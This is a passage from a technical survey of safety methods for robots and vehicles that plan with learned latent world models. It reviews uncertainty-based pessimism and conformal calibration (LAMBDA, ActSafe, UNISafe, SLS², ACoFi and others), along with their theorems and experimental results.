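An obstacle can be missing from a latent state even when the encoder didn't discard it. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a recurrent state space model in the driving simulator CARLA and a small classifier that detects obstacles from the latent state. They applied the classifier both to latent states that the encoder had just updated with an image and to states from an imagined rollout.

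The classifier detected obstacles with an AUROC of 0.85 on the encoded states, 0.79 after one imagined step, and 0.71 after fifteen. The encoder had kept much of the information, and the latent dynamics gradually lost it. In the maze, by contrast, the encodings of the two scenes in a pair were almost identical before any rollout. Running the same classifier before and after a rollout therefore helps a designer decide whether to repair the encoder or the dynamics.

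The evidence comes from a single trained model. Kwon and colleagues trained the classifier only on encoded states, so part of the decline may reflect its lack of training on predicted ones. They also measured the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. This disagreement had an AUROC of 0.52 for detecting the presence of an obstacle, hardly better than chance, and the networks' predictions remained similar even as the rollouts lost the obstacle.

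## Pessimism based on the model's own uncertainty

An agent can't see where its world model is wrong, but it can estimate where the model is likely to be wrong and keep away. Pessimism means judging safety by the worst outcome that the estimated uncertainty allows. The case for it rests on three claims:

- World models go wrong mainly where training data are scarce.
- Uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement of several networks, are high in those places.
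- A kind of failure that is missing from the data must lie in such a place, so an agent that avoids uncertain regions also avoids failures it has never seen.

The claim about scarce data has some support, since Hansen and Wang found hallucinations concentrated in situations with little training data. But Tian and colleagues' model had plenty of data and still predicted half the actual movement, because the recorded positions were wrong. Disagreement between networks reflects what the data leave undetermined, so training several networks on the same wrong positions would not increase it. Nor would giving them all a latent state with the hazard missing.

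### LAMBDA: the highest cost among five models

LAMBDA, the agent that As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduced, samples five versions of its recurrent state space model. Training five models separately would be expensive, so LAMBDA trains one, fits a Gaussian distribution to the network weights that training passes through, and draws five sets of weights from it. Each version simulates 15 steps from the same latent state under the same policy. LAMBDA then solves

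$$\max_\pi\;\max_{j\le 5} J^R_{\theta_j}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\le 5} J^C_{\theta_j}(\pi)\le b,$$

where $\theta_j$ are the weights of the $j$-th version. Taking the highest reward estimate encourages the agent to try promising behavior, and taking the highest cost estimate is meant to keep it safe. Suppose the five cost estimates for a policy are 3, 8, 12, 15 and 30, and the limit is 25. An agent that averaged them would get 13.6 and accept the policy, while LAMBDA rejects it.

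The method of As and colleagues assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. Even if they are, the highest of five cost estimates isn't an upper bound on the real cost. If the distribution of weights were exactly right, the real cost of a given policy would be like a sixth draw from the same distribution, and it would exceed the other five one time in six. Training also favors policies with low estimated costs in the sampled models, which can make the real cost exceed all five estimates more often.

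The table shows results from images in Safety Gym with a cost limit of 25. Test cost is an average over ten episodes of 1,000 steps each.

| Task | Return | Test cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Point, harder goal task | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, easier goal task | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point, pushing a box | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
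| Point, pressing buttons | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Doggo, easier goal task | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

After training, LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison to stay below the cost limit on all six tasks. During training, its average cost was above 25 per 1,000 steps on five of them, and safety during learning remains an open question for As et al. In the box-pushing task, LAMBDA barely moved the box because the box hides the goal from the camera. When the researchers made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

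A version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models was less safe and earned less reward. It estimated both reward and cost differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of LAMBDA's safety comes from pessimism about cost.

### What ActSafe proves

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, prove a statement about the real environment that covers learning as well. It applies to a different class of models, Gaussian processes. For every state and action, a Gaussian process gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an error bar $\sigma_n(s,a)$, which widens away from the data. Here $n$ counts the episodes so far. If the true dynamics $f^*$ belong to a known class of smooth functions, there is a factor $\beta_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

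$$|f^*(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for each component of the state, in every state, for every action and after every episode.

Let $\mathcal M_n$ be the set of all dynamics that stay within the error bars from every episode so far. The true dynamics are in this set, so the real cost of a policy can't exceed the worst cost in the set:

$$J^C(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J^C_f(\pi).$$

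ActSafe starts with policies already known to be safe. It adds a new policy only if the worst-case cost of a nearby safe policy, plus an allowance for the difference between the two, is within the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the real expected cost is therefore within the limit in every episode, including the first, although the cost incurred in a single episode can still exceed it.

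The agent would learn little if it always stayed with known safe policies. ActSafe begins by choosing the safe policies that lead to the most uncertain situations. The new data narrow the error bars, which lets it certify more policies. By a second part of the theorem, after enough episodes ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach this way. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

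The theorem's assumptions remove the need for most of the five conditions. The agent observes the full state, so there is no encoder, and it knows the cost function. Error bars on the dynamics model replace the requirement that it be accurate, and they hold because the designer knows how smooth the dynamics are. The theorem also requires Gaussian noise and at least one safe policy to start with.

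In pendulum and cartpole tests using Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the model's average prediction did incur costs, which is good evidence that pessimism helps when the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. However, ActSafe ended up with less reward than the other agents.

The image-based version keeps the idea but not the proof. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent state space models and approximates the worst case by adding a penalty to the predicted cost:

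$$\mathbb E_\phi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\hat c_t+\lambda\,\|\sigma_t\|\big)\Big]\le b.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ measures how much the ensemble members disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. With a suitable $\lambda$, the left side is an upper bound on the real cost. However, As et al. treat $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter, and nothing shows that the disagreement of neural networks is a valid error bar. They also drop the assumption of a safe starting policy, and instead let the agent collect data for 200,000 of the 5 million steps with no safety requirement.

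In Safety Gym, the image-based ActSafe had far lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly less reward. SafeDreamer's background version generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on safety and reward, although in Huang and colleagues' own tests it had a much lower cost than LAMBDA. Such rankings evidently depend on the setup. The ActSafe study used a cost limit of 25, while Huang and colleagues used 2, and ActSafe ran on an older version of the recurrent model than SafeDreamer.

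### A car that jumps out of an obstacle

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a failure that is missing from the model's training data. A simulated car must avoid a gray circle and a purple rectangle, but no car in the data enters the rectangle. When a rollout takes the car into the rectangle, the model has no data on what happens there, and the next predicted image shows the car somewhere else, in a safe place. A safety value computed from such rollouts treats the rectangle as harmless.

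The predicted latent state after the jump looks ordinary, so a detector that examines only predicted states does not flag it. The check has to cover the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action. UNISafe, proposed by Seo and colleagues, adds such a check to the latent safety filter.

After training the world model, they freeze it and train an ensemble of small networks on its latent transitions, ten for the car and five for a robot arm. Network $k$ receives the latent state and the action and predicts a Gaussian distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state. The uncertainty is the Jensen–Rényi divergence of the $K$ predictions,

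$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz,$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy. The first term measures the spread of all the predictions together, and the second subtracts the spread that the networks themselves expect.

Suppose the car is on gravel and its next position is partly random. If all five networks predict the same broad distribution, their mixture is that distribution and $u=0$. If they instead predict narrow distributions of equal width that don't overlap, $u=\ln 5\approx 1.61$. So $u$ measures missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and excludes randomness that the networks have learned to model. The drawback is that when the networks greatly overestimate the randomness, their distributions overlap and the same disagreement about the average outcome produces a smaller $u$.

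UNISafe then treats every transition with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure. With $\ell_\mu(z)$ as the output of the usual failure classifier and $\kappa$ as a positive scaling factor, the new margin is

$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_\mu(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

The rest of the reachability computation stays the same. The resulting filter avoids situations where every available action would eventually lead to unfamiliar states, just as it avoids states from which the car can no longer stop. It therefore intervenes before the next action itself becomes uncertain.

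### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction. For a Jenga-playing robot, they held back 30 recorded trajectories and found the 90th percentile of the transition uncertainties in each. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as $\epsilon$. With at least 90 percent probability, at least 90 percent of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same source will have uncertainty at or below $\epsilon$.

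The calibration guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed dangers, because the calibration uses no unfamiliar data. For example, if a useless ensemble produced $u=0.1$ for every transition, the threshold would be 0.1 and the guarantee would hold, but the filter would never raise an alarm.

The filter's error rates depend strongly on the threshold. In one test, the training data for the simulated car contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter labeled 5 percent of unsafe states safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56 percent. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 3 percent, but increased the share of safe states labeled unsafe from 7 to 15 percent. The calibrated threshold worked well in this test, but the conformal guarantee alone gave no reason to expect that so few unsafe states would be labeled safe.

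### Simulation and robot results

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones, so the model had little data on the area close to the obstacle. The original latent safety filter labeled 30 percent of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe mislabeled only 5 percent. The fallback policy was also tested from 181 difficult starting states, in which the car faced the obstacle but could still avoid it. It succeeded in 63 percent of them without the uncertainty check and 82 percent with it. Over all safe starting states, the success rates were about equal, at 98 and 97 percent.

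With 500 or more random trajectories in the data, both filters classified states equally well (97 percent balanced accuracy). Without any, the original filter performed at chance, while UNISafe reached 84 percent. This fits the argument for pessimism well, because the uncertainty check helped only where failures were missing from the data.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the others. The table covers 1,000 random starts with a DreamerV3 task policy. One version of UNISafe replaces the divergence with the variance of the networks' average predictions, a measure that doesn't separate missing knowledge from randomness. COMBO, adapted here as a safety filter, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty.

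| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe with variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but a fifth of the attempts still failed. With the divergence, the arm finished its task much more often than with the simpler variance, but it was no safer.

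Wang and colleagues point out that the COMBO paper had reported settings in which explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. In this task, however, avoiding them worked worse than using them. Seo and colleagues also trained a task policy with an uncertainty penalty in its reward, similar to the one in the image-based ActSafe. This policy failed 63 percent of the time on its own and 26 percent of the time with UNISafe as a filter. A policy trained with a penalty can still take an uncertain action if the predicted reward is high enough, whereas the filter blocks any action above the threshold.

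On a real robot, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82 percent of the runs with the original filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe. The blocks were arranged as in training, and a replayed sequence doesn't react to the filter's corrections, so this test measures only how well the filter prevents known mistakes, not whether the robot can finish a game.

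Seo and colleagues claim no guarantee for the whole system. They note that a prediction can be wrong even for a familiar transition, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. In a later test on a slippery road, for example, the ensemble's members agreed on a wrong prediction.

### Imagined rollouts drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues raised the most serious objection to this approach in April 2026. They found that rollouts in recurrent state space models tend to return to latent states that were common in training, even when the real robot would be somewhere else. The networks agree in those states, so disagreement can stay low when the rollout is wrong. Engineers usually expect errors in a long rollout to push it away from the data, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes, which would make disagreement rise with the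 error.

They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different robots run or hop. For each task they did five training runs of a million steps, and they repeated everything with two versions of the recurrent model. An ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state, much as in UNISafe. The tests went as follows:

1. From each trained agent's rollouts, the researchers picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.
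2. From each starting point, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, with the policy choosing the actions.
3. A decoder turned each latent state into body positions.
4. The simulator executed the same actions from the same starting point, and the researchers measured the distance between predicted and actual positions.

At every step, the averages for each kind of starting point cover 500 rollouts per task. The position error grew throughout the imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. The disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same low level, so the warning disappeared while the error was still growing.

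The imagined rollouts also overestimated reward. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states mostly come from successful behavior, so a rollout that drifts toward them predicts success. They didn't measure safety costs, but the same drift would be dangerous for a safety model. If most recordings show a car driving safely, a rollout that should end in a hazard could drift back to an empty floor.

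Part of the measured error may come from the test itself. The policy chose its actions in response to imagined states, and the simulator then replayed them without feedback. In such a replay, a small difference at the start can make a running robot fall, while a deployed policy would observe the stumble and adjust its actions. The decoder is a less likely source of the error, because predictions from image-corrected latent states stayed accurate for familiar starts.

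The evidence that rollouts are drawn to familiar regions comes from two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. The measured mismatch between error and disagreement is stronger evidence, and it fits Kwon and colleagues' driving model, in which the networks kept agreeing while the obstacle disappeared from the rollouts. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models learn their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty measure wouldn't be enough.

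### How far one-step checks escape the problem

The same study treats disagreement over a single step as informative, and its method for picking unfamiliar states depends on this. UNISafe benefits because, while the robot is running, each check starts from a latent state that the latest image has just corrected and looks only one step ahead, so there is no long rollout in which the warning could weaken.

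During training, UNISafe uses imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm. But if the step into the purple rectangle has an uncertainty above the threshold, its margin is negative, and the safe-looking states after the jump can't raise the safety value above that margin. The image-based ActSafe is more vulnerable to such jumps because it adds up costs. Suppose a car would actually spend 40 steps in a hazard at a cost of 1 each, but the rollout jumps to safety after one uncertain step. The predicted total then includes one penalty instead of a cost of 40.

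UNISafe still can't detect errors that build up slowly. If each predicted step is off by a centimeter in the same direction and none exceeds the threshold, the imagined car is 30 centimeters from the correct position after 30 steps, and the safety value learned from such rollouts is wrong.

Even the one-step signal isn't always reliable. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen uncertainty measures on four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze after training and checked whether each measure, computed from the images the agent actually saw, was higher in the new room than in familiar ones. An ensemble of latent predictors had an AUROC of 0.33 with DreamerV3, worse than guessing, and 0.83 with EMERALD. The new room had familiar-looking walls, and most of the measures were lower there than in familiar rooms.

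Wen and colleagues propose an alternative, LucidWM, in which the network that predicts the next latent state also estimates how much experience supports the prediction. Each step gets a trust value between 0 and 1, and the trust in a rollout is the product of its steps' values. With a trust of 0.95 per step, a 15-step rollout has a trust of 0.46. A step with low trust lowers the trust in the rest of the rollout, even if the rollout returns to familiar states. LucidWM scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on the maze test, depending on the world model.

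LucidWM multiplies predicted rewards by trust, so that uncertain rewards count for less. Doing the same with predicted costs would make an unfamiliar route look safe, because it would lower the route's predicted cost. Uncertainty about costs has to count against the plan, as it does in ActSafe and UNISafe.

### An agent that stalls

Unfamiliar situations are often harmless, and an agent that avoids them all may get little done. In the block task, UNISafe raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1 to 8 percent. With a different task policy trained by imitation, it cut failures from 44 to 15 percent, but unfinished attempts rose from 4 to 28 percent. Safe successes rose only from 52 to 57 percent, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts. How much this helps depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished attempt.

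In the car experiments, a car that avoids the obstacle may drive into an area that is safe but not covered by the data. To keep the filter usable, Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there, using the car's true position from the simulator. A real robot with only a camera wouldn't have this information.

A penalty on cost can have the same effect. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, an average uncertainty penalty of 0.025 per step is enough to reach the limit, even for a car that never goes near a hazard. Such an agent also never collects the data that would make it less uncertain. ActSafe addresses this with an exploration phase that rewards uncertainty as long as the pessimistic cost estimate stays within the limit, but the method needs some safe policies to start from.

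If even UNISafe's fallback action has an uncertainty above the threshold, Seo and colleagues have the robot halt and ask for help. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block had a new color and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm next to a standing tower, but a car moving at 1 m/s would roll another 50 centimeters before it stopped.

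## Calibrating the model's error against real observations

Disagreement between networks is an unreliable warning of model error, but an agent can measure that error directly after each real step. Conformal prediction uses a record of these errors to compute a limit that the next error will probably not exceed.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a designer holds back nine recorded steps from training and measures the distance between the car's predicted and real positions at each. The errors, sorted, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20 centimeters. The designer wants a limit that the next error will exceed at most 20 percent of the time.

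With $n$ errors and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, split conformal prediction uses the $k$-th smallest error as the limit, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

Here $k=\lceil 10\times 0.8\rceil=8$, so the limit is 11 centimeters.

The proof depends only on the ranks of the errors. If the next step comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It exceeds 11 centimeters only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. A bad model gets a larger limit, but the method works for any model, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) emphasize in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

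A small sample can't support high confidence. With nine recorded errors and a miss rate of 5 percent, the formula sets the limit at the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the limit is infinite. The designer would need at least 19 recorded steps to get a finite limit.

The 80 percent in this example is an average over calibration sets as well as over new steps. A different set of nine recordings would give a different limit, and about one set in five gives a limit that holds for fewer than 70 percent of new steps. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration errors and a target of 90 percent, the limit typically holds for between 88 and 92 percent of new cases.

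The guarantee is also an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about one group, which makes up 90 percent of cases, and always wrong about the other 10 percent. It is still right 90 percent of the time. If the car spends a tenth of its time near hazards, a 90 percent limit could therefore fail at every step near a hazard. Something similar happened in the maze study, where a filter accepted about 2 percent of all hazards but 15 percent of those caused by the block.

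### SLS²: planning with calibrated margins

*Pixels to Proofs* introduced the planner SLS² in June 2026. Its world model is a joint-embedding model based on LeWorldModel. In the safety experiments, the latent state $z$ combines the encoding of the current image with the change since the previous one, which gives the model information about speed. The method has four parts, where $f$ denotes the latent dynamics.

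1. *Error ellipsoids.* The designer computes the model error $e=z'-f(z,a)$ for recorded transitions and gives each error the score $r=e^\top\Sigma(z,a)^{-1}e$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the directions in which errors tend to be large. Conformal prediction supplies a limit $q$ for the score, and the errors with $r\le q$ form an ellipsoid.
2. *In-domain region.* A second ellipsoid contains about 90 percent of the latent states in the calibration data. The planner has to stay inside it.
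3. *Constraint classifier.* A small network gives each latent state a safety score. The designer applies it to held-out images of violations and sets a threshold $\eta$ that all but a tolerated share of them fail to reach. The planner treats only states that score at least $\eta$ as safe.
4. *A tube of possible states.* The planner computes a sequence of actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. The tube contains every latent state the system could reach if each error stays in its ellipsoid. The whole tube has to be in the in-domain region and satisfy the classifier.

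Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose the latent state is a single number and each step adds an error of up to 1. After ten steps without corrections, the state can be 10 away from the plan. If the feedback rule halves the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 2. SLS² is named after system level synthesis, the method that optimizes the plan and the feedback rule together.

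### The theorem and the data it needs

Let $\mathcal R_k$ be the part of the tube for step $k$, and let $\delta$ be the tolerated probability of failure over a horizon of $T$ steps. The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* concludes that

$$\Pr\big(z_k\in\mathcal R_k\text{ for all }k\le T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The proof assigns each step a failure probability of $\delta/T$. If each new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, the error leaves its ellipsoid at a given step with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the probability that it does so at any of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. If the error stays inside its ellipsoid at every step, the latent state stays in the tube, because the planner built the tube to contain the effects of all errors inside the ellipsoids.

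To keep the failure probability over 20 steps to 5 percent, each step can have a failure probability of at most 0.0025. The limit $q$ is then finite only if $\lceil (n+1)\times 0.9975\rceil\le n$, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions. With exactly 399, $q$ is the largest of their scores, so one bad prediction in the recordings determines the size of every ellipsoid. In general, $T$ steps with a total failure probability of $\delta$ require $n\ge T/\delta-1$ transitions. A 1,000-step episode at the same 5 percent would therefore need at least 19,999. The experiments used between 40,000 and 100,000 transitions for calibration, which is enough for either length.

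The main text describes these data as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert rollouts as the training data. If the model was trained on these transitions, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones, which would make the ellipsoids too small. Steps from the same rollout also resemble each other, so the 40,000 transitions provide less information than 40,000 independent ones would.

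The theorem concerns latent states over one horizon, which was 5 or 10 steps in the experiments. Several gaps remain between this and physical safety:

- The classifier may label a state in the tube incorrectly. Its threshold has a separate error rate, which the theorem doesn't include.
- The encoder may omit the hazard, in which case the latent state can stay in the tube while the robot hits something.
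- The planner approximates the latent dynamics as linear around the plan. The proof doesn't add a margin for the difference.
- As with a shield that looks only a few steps ahead, nothing guarantees that another safe plan exists when the horizon ends.

The experiments tolerated a miss rate of 0.1 for two tasks and 0.4 for the third. *Pixels to Proofs* doesn't specify whether this rate applies to each step or to the whole horizon. Even if it applies to the whole horizon, the theorem allows the system to leave its tube on up to 40 percent of plans in the third task. Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily cause a safety violation, so the robot can be much safer than the theorem guarantees.

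### What the margins achieved

The safety tests used three simulated tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, an arm moved a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimeters. In Rope, two arms carried a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

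| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints without error margins, with in-domain region | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Same constraints without error margins or in-domain region | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because it removes only the margins for model error and keeps the world model, the classifier and its threshold. On Cube, removing the margins lowers the share of safe trials from 94 to 31 percent. This is good evidence that a plan that is safe under the latent dynamics can cause real violations when it has no margin for model error. It is weaker evidence for the calibration itself, because a fixed margin of similar size might have worked equally well, and the researchers didn't report such a test. A margin also keeps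 plans away from the edge of the classifier's safe set, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

On Reacher, the margins made no difference to safety. The in-domain region had no consistent effect, since safety was slightly better with it on Cube and slightly worse on Rope.

The reachability filter follows Nakamura and colleagues' method, but the SLS² researchers trained it on their own latent model. On Rope it did worse than using no constraints. According to *Pixels to Proofs*, the filter's value function failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Nakamura and colleagues had much better results with their filter on other tasks, so these figures may reflect this implementation more than reachability in general.

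Thirty-five trials without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 8 percent. SLS² also reached the goal in only 89 percent of the Rope trials, compared with 100 percent for the planner without constraints, and needed 0.65 seconds to plan each step. A car moving at 1 m/s would travel 65 centimeters in that time, which is more than its stopping distance. The researchers also tested their planner on real robot arms, but only without safety constraints.

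### Measuring the error in meters

Distances in latent space have no direct physical meaning, so *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates predicted motion instead. It freezes a LeWorldModel and trains one network to convert the model's imagined rollouts into the vehicle's future positions and headings. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image.

The calibration score is the largest error in a recorded trajectory, after dividing each error by its typical size at that step. A single limit on this score covers every step, so the failure probability doesn't have to be divided among them. A 5 percent failure rate requires at least 19 recorded trajectories, regardless of their length.

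The planner accepts the start of a plan only if the vehicle can then stop while keeping the whole tube out of the unsafe areas. This rule is meant to exclude plans that leave the vehicle moving too fast to stop at the end of the horizon. In 288 simulated parking trials, the vehicle never violated a constraint. A tractor and trailer parked successfully in 82 percent of trials with the shield. Without the shield, they parked successfully in 60 percent and violated a constraint in 34 percent.

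The guarantee covers a plan that the vehicle executes without replanning, and it holds only at the boundaries between blocks of actions. It also assumes that the network that identifies unsafe areas doesn't miss any that matter, because the calibration covers only the motion.

### Adapting the limit during deployment

A limit from old recordings doesn't change when the floor becomes slippery. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every observation. The method replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

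$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. A lower working rate gives a higher limit. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a step size of $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

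for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. With the settings above and $\alpha_1=0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.017 after 1,000 steps, so at most 21.7 percent of the steps are misses. After 100 steps it is 0.17, which allows 37 percent.

The proof needs no assumptions about the data because the limit becomes infinite when $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, and no error exceeds an infinite limit. Starting from 0.2, $\alpha_t$ reaches zero after five misses in a row. The theorem therefore does not specify when the misses occur, and five consecutive misses could be enough for a car to enter a hazard.

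### ACoFi and the learned safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to adjust the threshold at which a latent safety filter takes control. Its method, ACoFi, compares two estimates of the proposed action's safety value. The learned function $Q(z_t,a_t)$ gives the first before the step. After the step, the filter computes the second, $R_t$, by inserting the latent state from the latest image into the discounted reachability equation.

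The score is $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,0\}$. If the first estimate, $Q(z_t,a_t)$, is 0.5 and the second, $R_t$, is 0.3, the score is 0.2. If the second estimate is 0.6, the score is zero. Large scores make the filter more cautious.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the next learned safety value falls below its predicted lower bound in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. They call this a "soft safety guarantee" and state that ACoFi doesn't certify the fallback policy. Both the value and the bound come from learned functions, so the theorem limits how often the bound is too high when checked against the filter's own value function.

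The experiments have the same limitation, since they count a step as unsafe when the learned safety value is negative, and the study doesn't report how often the car entered a hazard. The Safety-Gymnasium car had to complete the harder goal task from images, with DreamerV3 as the task policy. In episodes of 1,000 steps, it averaged 287 unsafe steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at $\alpha=0.1$. Both filters also reduced the average number of goals reached from 5.9 to about 1.

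### Widening the set when predictions fail

Cao and Bansal use the model error itself as the score. At each step, their filter computes $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$, where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state and $z_t$ the one that the encoder reports. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then evaluates the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted next state:

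$$\bar V=\min\big\{V(z):\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})\big\}.$$

If $\bar V$ is too low, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, but a state within the radius has a value of −0.1. An ordinary latent safety filter would accept the action, while this one rejects it.

The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from reaching latent vectors that correspond to no real situation. Its value comes from conformal prediction on recorded trajectories. When a run begins, the filter uses the full cap because it has no error data from that run yet.

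The test with the slippery zone, where the car moves faster than in any of the 1,500 training trajectories, shows why the choice of score matters. In the reported run, the disagreement of UNISafe's ensemble stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. ACoFi's score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because its value function had learned from the same wrong dynamics and rated the new states as at least as safe as expected. The model error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

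The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. In ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Cao and Bansal then deliberately made the model's predictions wrong by changing the length of its time step or delaying its images. With these errors, their filter had the highest success rate, and UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often left the task unfinished because it classified many states as unfamiliar and kept overriding the policy. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had in ordinary conditions. They argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because a toppled vase can't be undone.

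The researchers tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each filter in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the replay suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented hardly any, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. Like UNISafe's Jenga test, these replays measure only how well each filter interrupts a known mistake.

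### Why covering the error isn't a safety guarantee

Cao and Bansal's theorem combines the adaptive rule with the calibrated cap. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps at which the model error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps in a trajectory that may exceed the cap, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of trajectories that may break this rule. The settings on the real arm were $\alpha=0.2$, $\lambda=0.05$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.25$. For a 100-step run, the theorem guarantees that, with 75 percent probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most 62 percent of steps.

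A tighter bound still wouldn't establish safety. Even when the true next latent state is within the radius, the filter evaluates it with a value function learned from the wrong dynamics, and the fallback policy was learned from the same dynamics. On the slippery road, the function's values are based on the car moving at normal speed from the next step on. Taking the lowest value within the radius adds a margin, but nothing shows that the margin is large enough to cover all the later errors.

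The method can also react to an error only after observing it. If a car has driven on dry floor for a minute, the method's radius is small when the car reaches the first patch of ice. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

### The planner changes the data

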